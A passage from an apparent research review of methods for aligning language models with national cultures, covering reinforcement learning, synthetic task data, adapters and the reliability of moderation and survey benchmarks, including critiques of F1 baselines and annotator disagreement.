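Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, kept the WVS as their source but changed the training signal. They selected 62 questions on which countries' dominant answers differ and turned each country's dominant answer into a statement. One statement for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. They then sorted the statements into eight themes, such as religion and gender roles.

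For training, they took 500 of CultureLLM's reworded questions per country and discarded the answers. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, writes several replies to each question, and GPT-4o-mini compares every reply with the country's statements on the closest theme. A reply scores 1 if it supports at least one statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. Reinforcement learning then makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage over the other replies:

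advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four replies score 1, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The evasive reply becomes less likely even though its reward was 0.

Zhao and colleagues tested the result on the WVS, Hofstede's questionnaire and 58 of CultureLLM's content-moderation sets. The table averages the individual results for nine countries. Survey match is scored from 0 to 100, and moderation is scored by F1.

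| Method | Survey match | Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.5 | 41.2 |
| Survey answers as examples in the prompt | 75.1 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one model per country | 75.9 | 42.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, joint model | 79.5 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 48.3 |
| CultureRL, joint model | 82.8 | 48.2 |

The joint model with supervised fine-tuning and the separate CultureRL models matched the survey equally well, but their moderation scores differed by six points. The prompting method, which Choenni and Shutova developed for value questions, improved the survey match but lowered the moderation score by almost ten points. Someone choosing among these methods by survey alignment alone could easily pick the wrong one for moderation.

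CultureRL's separate models improved on the untrained model by 10 to 14 points for Brazil, China, Iraq and Turkey, but by less than five for the other five countries. Sorting the statements into themes also helped. When GPT-4o-mini instead compared replies with all of a country's statements at once, the Turkish moderation score fell from 57.4 to 50.6.

CultureRL may do better than fine-tuning because it teaches norms rather than only option numbers, or because its reward also discourages evasion. Zhao and colleagues describe the trained model's replies as shorter and more decisive, which fits the second explanation. Less evasion may also explain CultureLLM's gains. Separating the two explanations would require counting the non-answers before and after training and running the Turkish model on Brazilian posts, but the main results include neither check.

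GPT-4o-mini, the judge that gives the rewards, also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 81% of 101 replies, all assessed against Chinese norms.

In another test, GPT-4o compared open-ended replies and preferred CultureRL to supervised fine-tuning for most cultures. But GPT-4o was given the country's survey statements as a guide, so the test largely measures what CultureRL was trained to do. One user asked whether a person who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The Iraqi CultureRL model answered yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture, while the fine-tuned model acknowledged the conflict and offered points to consider. The researchers present the first reply as better. It fits the survey better, but someone who has broken with their family may need the second.

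### Conversations as training data

Two other methods use the WVS only for evaluation. A gain on the WVS shows that training on a different kind of material transfers to survey answers, but not whether it transfers to a task.

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained smaller models on simulated social conversations, a method they call CLCA. GPT-4 moved existing scenarios to local settings, for example from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. Llama-3.1-70B then played both participants, each with a private goal. After filtering, each of five countries had between 69 (Japan) and 143 (United Kingdom) conversations. A model also labelled the intention behind each turn, including any cultural expectation that might explain it. The smaller models learned to continue the conversations and to state the intentions.

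The test consisted of 44 WVS questions on social values, which each model answered as 1,000 survey respondents from each country. The researchers measured the mismatch between the model's answers and people's with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. It fell from 0.601 to 0.511 for Llama-3.1-8B. The other six models improved by at most 0.043, and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse.

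To find out what caused Llama's improvement, the researchers changed its training data.

| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| Social conversations and intentions | 0.511 |
| Social conversations only | 0.570 |
| Intentions only | 0.604 |
| Dialogues about mathematics | 0.582 |
| Dialogues based on Wikipedia articles about the culture | 0.601 |
| Role-play about local dishes, festivals and similar facts | 0.613 |

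Social behaviour with an explanation helped, but cultural facts did not, even when written as dialogue. Mathematical dialogues contain almost no cultural content, yet they produced nearly two thirds of the gain from social conversations alone. That gain vanished when the researchers made these dialogues longer. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may therefore mean little, and only the full combination clearly stands out.

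Even that result isn't a completely independent test of transfer to the survey. The role-play instructions described each culture using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map, for example as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately secular". The map is calculated from WVS answers, so some survey information reached the training data.

The conversations also contain dubious explanations. In one, a security guard in a Chinese shopping mall offers to escort a tourist to the toilet, and the label attributes this to the Chinese custom of respecting older people, though the guard is 35 and the tourist is 45. In a small check, annotators from the five countries accepted 79% of the cultural explanations on average, but only 61% of the German ones.

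### Word associations as training data

*ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2026) uses native speakers' word associations from large psychological studies, in which people saw a word and named the first three words that came to mind. For "red", Americans tend to give words such as "danger" and "stop", while Chinese speakers give "happiness" and "luck". Unlike CLCA's conversations, these associations come from people in the culture, and they contain no survey answers.

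The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to list the associations for a word. They used reinforcement learning to teach the models to rank given associations by how often people produced them, with a reward based on the correlation between the model's ranking and the human ranking.

They then compared the models' answers with American and Chinese answers to 221 WVS questions. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, where lower is better.

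| Target and model | Untrained | Listing associations | Ranking associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Llama | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.288 |
| United States, Qwen | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.353 |
| China, Llama | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.334 |
| China, Qwen | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.374 |

Seven of the eight trained models improved, and the best Chinese result roughly matched that of an untrained Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. But listing American associations made Llama worse at predicting American answers, and neither training method was consistently better.

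The distance between a model's answers and survey answers can shrink merely because the model becomes less certain. After training on Chinese associations, Llama lowered its probability for believing in heaven from 97% to 85%, but it still had the majority view wrong, since only 12% of respondents in China believe in heaven. Qwen's probability fell from 71% to 18%, so its answer now matched the majority view. On the 50 questions where Americans and Chinese differ most, the number of Qwen's answers closer to the Chinese ones rose from 13 to 25. But Qwen overshot when asked how often ordinary people in the neighbourhood have to pay bribes. Its probability for "frequently" rose from 10% to 67%, while 36% of Chinese respondents chose that option.

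Word associations might be more useful for content moderation than for predicting survey answers. Chinese speakers associate "green" with "hat" because wearing a green hat means a man's partner is unfaithful. A moderator who did not know this could miss an insult, and no WVS question would help. The study did not test whether a model trained on such associations catches more insults.

### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

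Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues argue in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) that these methods start too late, and that developers can't align what isn't in the data. They sorted 5.6 million samples from datasets used at different stages of building and testing a model. Cultural content made up 65% of the sampled web text for pretraining, but 12% of a dataset for instruction training, 18% of one for preference training and 0.8% of one for reasoning. The researchers attribute the lower shares to the later stages' focus on subjects such as mathematics and code.

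The fall is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers examined whole documents from the web but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention a place or a custom. They also gave smaller languages far more weight than usual when sampling the web text. Still, the near absence of culture from the reasoning data is unsurprising, since most of those data are mathematical problems.

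Sahu and colleagues also tested two remedies on small models with about 3.35 billion parameters. They first took a finished model and trained it further on the 474,800 samples that they had classed as cultural in an instruction dataset. Its accuracy on NormAd rose by only 0.2 points, from 70.8%, and its score on a mathematics test fell by 5.0 points. This is weak evidence against adding cultural data in general, because the dataset consisted of 50,000 English prompts and their translations into 66 languages, and translation adds hardly any new customs.

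The second remedy worked better. They trained a base model on the full dataset after labelling each sample with details such as its topic, location and type of cultural content. The model scored 73.4% on NormAd, against 65.4% when trained on the same data without labels. The score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by one point. The labels added almost no facts about any culture, so the improvement suggests that the model made better use of what the data already contained. This result therefore fits the opposite view at least as well, that models contain more cultural knowledge than they normally use.

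Several other studies support that view. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered better when prompted in English with the culture named than in the local language without naming it. Adding a single culturally relevant word to the local-language prompt greatly reduced the difference. *x1* (2026) reports that models trained to reason in a culture's own language recall fewer cultural facts, but more accurate ones. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) assumes that models have already absorbed much cultural knowledge, and extracts it as chains of if-then statements. Xu and colleagues' CultureSPA method makes the same assumption, though what a model recalls may be a stereotype.

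*CultureForest* (2026) offers a way to separate the two problems. Each of its questions depends on three cultural norms, and the researchers check how many of them the model knows. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = sum over k of P(knows k norms) × P(correct when it knows k norms)

In a simplified example with invented figures, a model has learned most of the relevant norms for 60% of the questions. It answers 80% of those correctly and 40% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%. If supplying the norms for every question in the prompt raises accuracy to 80%, missing knowledge accounted for 16 percentage points of the original error rate. The remaining 20 points are failures to apply norms supplied in the prompt.

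Failures of that second kind were common in 2024. Even when *NormAd* supplied the relevant norm, the best models were right less than 82% of the time, compared with over 95% for people. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that adding facts is not always enough.

How much a model already knows probably depends on the culture. Sahu and colleagues found only one place in Africa and one in South America among the 50 that appeared most often in the cultural web text. For a country well described online, a developer can first try naming it in the prompt. Where the web has little about local customs, the model may not have learned them, and the developer will have to collect norms from people who live there.

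## Can the training data be built for the task itself?

Researchers can generate training data for the task itself. In the main test of this idea, the resulting models beat survey-trained ones on average in all five cultures, with the largest lead on the Chinese tasks. However, almost all of the Chinese lead over the best survey-trained model comes from spam detection, where a program that marked every message as spam would probably have scored higher.

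Task-aware data synthesis generates cultural training examples in the format of the downstream task. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* introduces a system for this called CultureManager. Researchers at the University of Virginia and NEC Laboratories America posted the study in February 2026 and published it at the ACL conference in July.

### From unlabelled comments to an adapter

For example, a developer who wants to detect stereotypes in Spanish comments would give CultureManager the names of the task and the culture, along with some unlabelled comments. In the experiments, the unlabelled examples made up a tenth of each task's data.

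GPT-4o then writes web searches, such as "Spanish cultural expressions of negative stance in social media" for another Spanish task. For some searches, the prompt includes a few of the real comments, so GPT-4o can reuse their keywords and subject matter. The researchers call the searches written without these comments task-agnostic, which is slightly misleading because the instruction still names the task.

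A search program retrieves the first ten Google results for each search, and GPT-4o condenses them into a short passage. GPT-4o then uses the passage to write new comments in the style of the real ones, and labels each 1 (contains a stereotype) or 0 (does not). The prompt specifies equal numbers of both. One comment labelled 1 claims that Spaniards only know how to dance flamenco and take siestas, while one labelled 0 describes a pleasant trip to the Basque Country.

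CultureManager pools the examples for a culture's tasks, about 1,000 in all, and trains one adapter on them. A router then selects the adapter for each new comment. The router is the original model, prompted to pick the most relevant culture from a list, or "Others". If it picks Spanish, the program adds the Spanish adapter to the model, which then outputs 1 or 0. If it picks "Others", the original model outputs the label without an adapter.

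The Spanish examples also show that training data can have the right format and still be about the wrong thing. Li and colleagues, who assembled the tests, say the test comments come from discussions of immigration news, so many of the stereotypes in them are probably about immigrants. The stereotypes in the printed synthetic comments are about Spaniards. In another comment labelled 1, the writer complains that foreigners think Spaniards live on paella and sangria, which reports a stereotype without endorsing it. No person checked the individual examples. The researchers who built the training data rely on GPT-4o for its accuracy and say that human checks would have made the method much harder to scale.

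### Scores in five cultures

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on ten of CultureLLM's test sets, two for each culture. The tasks were offensive language and hate speech in Arabic, racism and threats in Bengali, gender bias and spam in Chinese, negative stance and stereotypes in Spanish, and abuse and spam in Turkish. The table gives the average F1 for each culture.

| Method | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Spanish | Turkish |
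|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.97 | 48.18 | 29.96 | 48.39 | 44.14 |
| Anthropological prompt | 56.34 | 49.33 | 27.63 | 52.60 | 57.42 |
| Real task examples | 45.05 | 48.28 | 30.76 | 55.14 | 46.83 |
| Survey answers | 42.95 | 49.16 | 23.04 | 49.79 | 52.61 |
| Survey answers, joint model | 37.59 | 48.32 | 23.62 | 45.44 | 44.48 |
| CultureLLM | 49.73 | 46.30 | 31.78 | 53.39 | 58.52 |
| CultureLLM, joint model | 56.64 | 49.33 | 36.44 | 50.62 | 57.88 |
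| CultureManager | 57.18 | 51.53 | 49.57 | 54.71 | 61.69 |

CultureManager had the best average in every culture except Spanish, and the best score on seven of the ten tasks. The exceptions included Arabic offensive language, where it scored 69.39 and the prompt scored 76.15, and Spanish stereotypes, where it scored 51.35 and CultureLLM scored 57.62. The mismatch between the synthetic stereotypes and the immigration comments could explain the Spanish result.

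Over all ten tasks, CultureManager averaged 54.9 and the joint CultureLLM model came second with 50.2. Without the two spam tasks, they averaged 54.1 and 52.2. CultureManager's lead over the joint model on the Chinese tasks comes almost entirely from spam. On Chinese gender bias, CultureManager scored 35.63 and the joint model 35.54, but these scores need caution because both had a standard deviation of almost 15 points between training runs. The spam data Li and colleagues collected are text messages and product reviews in Chinese and emails in Turkish.

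The comparison with real task examples favors CultureManager, which had several times as many training examples, half of them positive. For the baseline, the researchers trained the model on the same tenth of each task's data that CultureManager used, but with labels. That is about 100 posts for most tasks, and for Bengali threats it would typically include about seven threats. A model trained on so few positive cases can easily learn to answer "no" almost every time. The result shows that many balanced synthetic examples can beat a few unbalanced real ones, but it is weak evidence on whether synthetic examples are better than the same number of real ones.

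The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B on CulturalBench, a set of true-or-false questions about local customs, from food to etiquette. Across five countries, CultureManager averaged 60.0, compared with 54.0 for the joint CultureLLM model and 42.2 without training. It ranked first in Germany, South Korea and Turkey, tied with the joint CultureLLM model in China, and ranked second to it in Spain. Searching the web for information about a country ought to help with questions about its customs, so this gain is easier to explain than the one on spam. However, each country has only 128 to 236 test items.

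### A program that always says yes

F1 can rise because a model gets better at recognising harmful posts, or merely because it labels more posts as harmful. A useful check is to calculate the F1 score that would result from labelling every post as harmful.

Let p be the share of posts that really belong to the positive class. The program flags every post, so its recall is 1, and a share p of its flags are correct, so its precision is p. Its F1 is therefore

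F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1 + p)

In the Chinese spam test, 482 of the 1,000 messages are spam, which gives 0.964/1.482, or 65.0 on a scale of 100.

| Task | Share positive | Always yes | Untrained | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic hate speech | 26.7% | 42.1 | 23.21 | 44.98 |
| Arabic offensive language | 20.1% | 33.5 | 38.72 | 69.39 |
| Bengali racism | 4.8% | 9.2 | 50.69 | 51.37 |
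| Bengali threats | 7.0% | 13.1 | 45.66 | 51.70 |
| Chinese gender bias | 7.2% | 13.4 | 16.67 | 35.63 |
| Chinese spam | 48.2% | 65.0 | 43.25 | 63.51 |
| Spanish negative stance | 14.8% | 25.8 | 50.68 | 58.08 |
| Spanish stereotypes | 10.9% | 19.7 | 46.09 | 51.35 |
| Turkish abuse | 34.9% | 51.7 | 50.47 | 70.40 |
| Turkish spam | 40.2% | 57.4 | 37.80 | 52.97 |

CultureManager scored below the program that always answers yes on both spam tasks, and only three points above it on Arabic hate speech. CultureManager may still have learned something about spam. A filter that flagged 300 of the Chinese messages, 250 of them correctly, would have an F1 of 64, slightly below the always-yes score, but would be far more useful.

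Still, the gain on Chinese spam could have come from flagging more messages, without any better judgement. If a share p of the messages are spam, a program that flags a share q at random has a precision of p and a recall of q, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q). Flagging 39% of the Chinese messages at random would match the untrained model's 43.25, and flagging 93% would match CultureManager's 63.51. Half of CultureManager's synthetic data are positive, which may well make a model more likely to answer yes. CultureManager gained at least 15 points on each of the four tasks where the untrained model scored below a program that always answers yes. The number of posts each model flagged would show whether this explains the gain, but the study reports only F1.

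On Arabic offensive language and Turkish abuse, CultureManager scores far higher than indiscriminate flagging could, so its results there can't be explained only by a greater readiness to flag posts. It must be able to tell many offensive posts from harmless ones on these tasks.

All this assumes that the scores are F1 for the positive class, which the study doesn't specify. The zero scores suggest that they are, because under macro-F1 the prompted model's 0 on Chinese gender bias would require practically every answer to be wrong or unusable. The Bengali scores suggest macro-F1 instead, since all eight methods scored between 49 and 54 on racism, and a program that never flagged anything would have a macro-F1 of 48.8. Li and colleagues also used macro-F1 for these test sets. If the scores are macro-F1, the always-yes program gets only 32.5 on Chinese spam and 28.7 on Turkish spam, and CultureManager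 easily beats it, but CultureManager's Bengali results would be barely better than never flagging a post.

### Larger models

Much of the benefit in Arabic disappeared when the researchers used Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the average F1 on the same Arabic and Bengali tasks.

| Method with the 70B model | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.11 | 33.01 |
| Anthropological prompt | 67.17 | 18.19 |
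| Survey answers | 63.29 | 37.22 |
| CultureLLM | 62.76 | 41.46 |
| CultureManager | 67.61 | 50.73 |

In Arabic, CultureManager beat the prompt by only 0.44 points, and both kinds of survey training made the model worse. The larger model apparently already had most of what the task required. In Bengali, CultureManager still beat CultureLLM by nine points and the untrained model by almost 18.

The Bengali lead is harder to interpret because the untrained 70B model did worse than the untrained 8B model, which scored 48.18. After training with CultureManager, the two scored nearly the same, 50.73 and 51.53. The larger model may have flagged too many harmless posts, and the training may have corrected that. If the scores are macro-F1, a model that never flagged a post would average 48.5, so flagging fewer posts could account for most of the improvement.

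The published version of *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* also compares CultureManager's 8B model with GPT-5.1, a much more capable OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5.1 was given a plain instruction and no extra training. It scored higher than CultureManager in Arabic (69.72 against 57.18), Bengali (55.28 against 51.53) and Turkish (70.27 against 61.69). CultureManager scored higher in Chinese (49.57 against 37.98) and Spanish (54.71 against 47.11). GPT-5.1's advantage was greatest on recognising insults, where it scored 89.51 on Arabic offensive language and 86.29 on Turkish abuse.

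The researchers conclude that even the strongest models still need fine-tuning. This doesn't follow, because they didn't fine-tune GPT-5.1 or try a better prompt with it, and without either it scored slightly higher on average than CultureManager (56.1 against 54.9). In Chinese, the two were level on gender bias, and GPT-5.1 did worse on spam, where neither matched the score from always answering yes. The figures support the weaker conclusion that a small model with suitable training can compete with a much larger one on some tasks, which is useful to a developer who has to keep costs down or run the model on their own computers.

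### What caused the gains?

To find out which parts of CultureManager matter, the researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. Using only the searches written without seeing the real comments gave results about as good as the full method's in every culture except Spanish. The Chinese results got worse when they used only the searches based on the comments.

The first result suggests that tailoring the searches to the comments helps little in most cultures. The final examples still had the task's format, because GPT-4o saw real comments when it wrote them. The gains may therefore come mostly from practising the task on balanced examples, and less from what the searches found. Tailoring may have helped in Spanish, the exception, because the real comments show what the task is about. Without them, a search on Spanish stereotypes could easily return pages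 on how foreigners see Spaniards.

The published version states that removing any part of the data synthesis consistently lowers performance, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the simpler searches did about as well on most tasks. The ablations also leave out the most informative comparison, which is training on balanced examples that GPT-4o writes in the same format with no web pages, or with pages about another country. If a model trained on these did equally well on Turkish posts, CultureManager's cultural material would not be what helps.

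In another experiment, the researchers trained the model first on a culture's survey answers and then on its synthetic task examples. This two-stage training did better than either kind alone in four of the five cultures. In Chinese, training on survey answers alone had lowered the average score from 29.96 to 23.04, so training data that look useless or harmful by themselves may still be a good starting point.

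Training on the survey first may help because the survey supplies general values and the task examples teach the model to apply them. It may also help because it gives the model more practice at choosing an option, which was probably the main contribution of survey answers when Adilazuarda and colleagues mixed them with NormAd. A third possible reason is that two-stage training uses more data. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have trained the Turkish model on German survey answers first. If the later Turkish examples then worked just as well, the Turkish values in the survey would have contributed nothing.

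### Separate adapters or one shared model

CultureManager trains a separate adapter for each culture to prevent cross-culture interference. Suppose the typical answer to a survey question is 1 in Turkey and 4 in Germany. Turkish examples make a shared model more likely to answer 1, and German examples make it less likely. If the input doesn't reveal the country, the model can at best split its probability between the two answers. If the input names the country, the model can learn both, but the two sets of examples still change the same weights.

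The evidence that such interference harms task performance is mixed. When trained on plain survey answers, the joint model did worse than the separate ones in four of five cultures. When trained on CultureLLM's rewordings, it did better in three of the five. The researchers take these results as confirming interference, but a joint model also learns from five times as many examples, and the extra data can outweigh the conflict between examples.

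The ablation gives clearer support. Training one adapter on all the synthetic data lowered performance by more than joint training on survey answers did. But each culture had its own pair of tasks, so the adapter had to learn different tasks as well as different cultures. Training on Chinese spam messages could have lowered performance on Arabic hate speech even if the two cultures had identical values. A cleaner test would use the same task in every culture.

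The router's accuracy in choosing the right adapter ranged from 90.4% for Turkish spam to 99.6% for the Bengali tasks. The choice was easy in these experiments because the five cultures have five different languages, so recognising a post's language would be enough to separate them. It would be much harder to tell a Mexican post from an Argentinian one, or to recognise that a post in English comes from Turkey. Routing also requires an extra call to the model for every post. The scores in the main table don't include routing errors, because they were calculated as if the culture were known.

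Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, choose adapters by the person instead of the country. Their program turns a description such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand" into a list of numbers. At each layer where it has adapters, a small router uses this list and the text to score eight adapters and picks the best two. It then computes

output = original output + g₁ × output of adapter 1 + g₂ × output of adapter 2

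The weights g₁ and g₂ depend on the scores and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Two people who ask the same question can therefore activate different adapters, and similar people can share one.

On a benchmark built from the World Values Survey, this method correctly predicted 50.46% of answers with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 45.25% for a shared model with all its weights retrained. It also beat systems that choose adapters from the text alone. With Qwen3-8B, its distance from the human distributions was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those systems.

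Sun and colleagues argue that a shared model must collapse towards an average that represents nobody. If half a population answers 1 and the other half 5, the average is 3, which no one chose. But their proof assumes that the model's output has a single peak and doesn't depend on who is asking, so it doesn't limit a language model that reads a description of the person. Their results support routing by demographic details, but don't show that shared models are bound to fail. The results come from survey answers and people's preferences between chatbot replies, so it is unclear whether the method would detect abusive posts any better.

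For a competition on value dilemmas from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions with answers from people in each country. They compared two designs, and the one with a shared adapter was more accurate.

| Design | Chinese | Indonesian | Sinhala | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 78.8% | 68.7% | 83.4% | 77.0% |
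| Shared adapter | 78.5% | 71.5% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

Part of the Sinhala gain came from 85 extra questions that the researchers adapted from school subjects. Without them, the shared adapter scored 87.3%, still almost four points better than the separate one. Sinhala had the fewest questions of its own, 203, and Chinese, with 790, gained nothing from sharing. A shared adapter may help most when a culture has little data. The model could also easily tell the three countries apart, because the languages differ and the prompts describe the cultural setting. This fits what Sahu and colleagues found when they added cultural labels to a shared model's training data.

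Developers can also compromise between the two designs. *Zhyper* (2025) trains a second network that produces an adapter from a written description of a culture. On CulturalBench, it scored higher than prompting and other fine-tuned models. In image generation, *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) reports interference when researchers merge the results of training on separate cultures. It adds a penalty when training on one culture changes the model's activations on examples from others, which reduced the interference but did not eliminate it.

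### Other data built for a task

The same idea works on a much larger scale in *SEA-Guard*, a family of safety classifiers for Southeast Asia. The classifiers judge whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated 870,000 training examples per language in eight languages, compared with CultureManager's roughly 1,000 per culture. One example might concern Songkran, the New Year festival, whose customs differ between Thailand and Myanmar.

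A language model is given a country, a topic and an intended level of harm, and writes each request as a local person of a certain age and sex. To label the request, a model reasons about it ten times, each time rating it from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) in steps of 0.25. The program then averages the ratings. If four runs give 0.5, four give 0.75 and two give 1, the average is 0.70, just above the threshold of 0.66 for "harmful". A single run would not have shown how close this request was to the threshold.

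The researchers discarded requests whose label didn't match the intended level of harm or that didn't fit the specified country. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting program could label with confidence, because a classifier might otherwise learn a shortcut, such as treating questions as safe and commands as harmful. CultureManager includes no such filter, although its synthetic comments could contain similar shortcuts.

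Thirty-two native speakers then reviewed 100 samples each. They judged 79.5% to be high quality, and another 12.3% had correct labels but awkward wording. The remaining 8.2%, mostly in Burmese, had problems with both. This review is far better evidence of quality than CultureManager offers. The concentration of problems in Burmese suggests that the weakest examples may come from the languages where the data is most needed.

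Tasawong and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. A model can't raise this score just by flagging more requests, because a model that gives every request the same rating scores only the percentage of requests that are harmful. On culturally sensitive requests in the local languages, the largest SEA-Guard model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 61.7. Two 8-billion-parameter PolyGuard models, trained on translated data, scored about 41. Google's ShieldGemma, a general safety classifier with 27 billion parameters, scored 59.4.

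The low PolyGuard scores suggest that translated examples miss local dangers, but these systems also differ in their base models and training. ShieldGemma's result indicates that a larger general model can get close without any data built for the region. A preliminary finding supports regional data more directly. Adding general safety examples to SEA-Guard's training raised its scores on general tests but lowered them on culturally sensitive ones. SEA-Guard is also a shared model, and the 12-billion-parameter version's scores differed by less than one point between languages.

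Some new synthetic data are made for general use. *C-Mining* (2026) describes a method that produces 50,000 instruction-reply pairs about cultural topics, and compares models trained on them with CultureLLM. The tests cover cultural knowledge and norms, so they can't show whether the pairs would help a moderator as much as examples in the moderator's own format.

If people have already labelled some cases, a developer may not need synthetic ones. In the value dilemmas competition, Llama answered half of the Chinese questions correctly in a preliminary test without training. After Kotalawala and Jayatilleke trained it on the three countries' data, it answered 78.5% correctly. They reused each of the 790 Chinese questions four times, with the options in a different order each time, so that every letter was the correct answer equally often. This kept the model from favouring a letter that was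 common in the training data. Adding written explanations to the training examples lowered average accuracy from 77.6% to 75.9%.

Changing how confident the model had to be before its "yes" counted also added 2.6 points on the Sinhala questions after training, though it gave the model no new knowledge of Sri Lanka. Before concluding that synthetic data improved a model's understanding of a culture, a developer could make the same adjustment to the untrained model and see how much of the gain remains.

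## How should success on a culture-sensitive task be measured?

To show that cultural training improved a model at a task, researchers need to score the model against correct answers supplied by people from the culture in question. They also need comparisons that rule out other reasons for a higher score.

### Where the correct answers come from

Researchers have to ask people whether a post is offensive, because it is offensive only if people find it so. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) describes a typical procedure. For each language (English, Urdu and Spanish), three native speakers, all postgraduate students of computer science, studied a guideline and labelled tweets as hateful or not. The label that at least two of them chose counted as correct.

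Such small panels make mistakes about their own country. Suppose that a share p of people there would call a post hateful. The chance that most of a panel of three call it hateful is

chance = p² × (3 − 2p)

which is 78% when p is 70%. So 22% of such posts get a label that most people in the country would reject, and with five annotators the figure is still 16%. The test would mark a model wrong on these posts even if it predicted the country's majority view perfectly.

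Definitions also vary between test sets. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), raters relabelled existing test sets under a single definition of hate speech. They disagreed with one another on 29% of the English texts, 22% of the Greek and 10% of the French. The original Greek set had flagged more tweets because its makers were looking for offensive language, which is broader than hate speech. A model's scores on the original Greek and French sets would therefore differ partly because of the definitions, regardless of what it knew about either culture.

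### One language, several standards

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested how much annotators' country affects their hate speech labels. For their dataset, CREHate, they had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts. Five people per country judged each post, and the majority label became that country's label.

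All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Any two countries disagreed on an average of 21.2%, from 16.3% for Australia and Britain to 26.0% for Singapore and South Africa. One comment complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Most of the Australian and British annotators called it hateful, but most of the Singaporeans, who live alongside Malays, did not. The correct answers in a test set labelled in English can thus depend on where its annotators live.

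Much of this disagreement is not cultural, though. When Lee and colleagues drew two panels of five at random from each post's 25 labels, ignoring country, the panels disagreed on about 19% of posts. For the average pair of countries, the rate was only two percentage points higher. This gap probably understates the effect of culture, because the random panels mixed countries, and two panels from the same country should disagree less. For Singapore and South Africa, the gap was seven points, far more than chance would produce.

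On these figures, a model that reproduced the South African labels perfectly would get 74% of the Singaporean ones right, so knowing Singapore better could add at most 26 points of accuracy. Researchers could detect cultural learning more easily by also reporting scores for the disputed posts alone. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, notes that models can rank differently when scored only on culturally sensitive questions.

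*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered much more of the world, asking 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. For each region, the study divided the agreement among annotators by their agreement with annotators elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means that annotators agreed with people in their own region no more than with people elsewhere. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, but 1.00 for China and culturally related countries.

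Davani and colleagues also sorted the annotators into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. The average ratio for these groups was 1.05, compared with 1.18 for the regions, although one group had a ratio of 1.46. Similar answers were therefore a poor predictor of whether two people would find the same comments offensive, which weakens the case for training moderation models on such answers. The evidence is limited because the researchers deliberately chose many comments that divide people, and everyone judged English text. Egyptians might agree with one another much more about posts in Arabic.

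A country may not have a single standard either. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compares online hate in three of Singapore's languages within a single year. The targets differed between languages, but people expressed their hate in similar moral terms. The language models that labelled the posts gave different estimates of how much hate there was, so they are a doubtful substitute for human annotators.

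Some commonly used tasks, such as spam detection, may depend little on cultural values, since a filter mainly has to recognise the wording and tricks that spammers use. Researchers could check a task before using it by asking people in several countries to label translations of the same examples. If people from other countries agree with the local labels as often as a second local panel does, the task can't measure how well a model has learned a culture's values.

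### Survey scores depend on how researchers ask

Survey alignment is easier to measure than task performance, but it is less stable than most studies assume. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one version the models gave only a number, and in the other they wrote out their reasoning first. He also compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, with sampling, which draws words according to their probabilities.

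The table shows the distance between the model's answers and those of the United States population when the model was asked in English. This distance is the average squared difference between the model's mean answer and the population's, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampling | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
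| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
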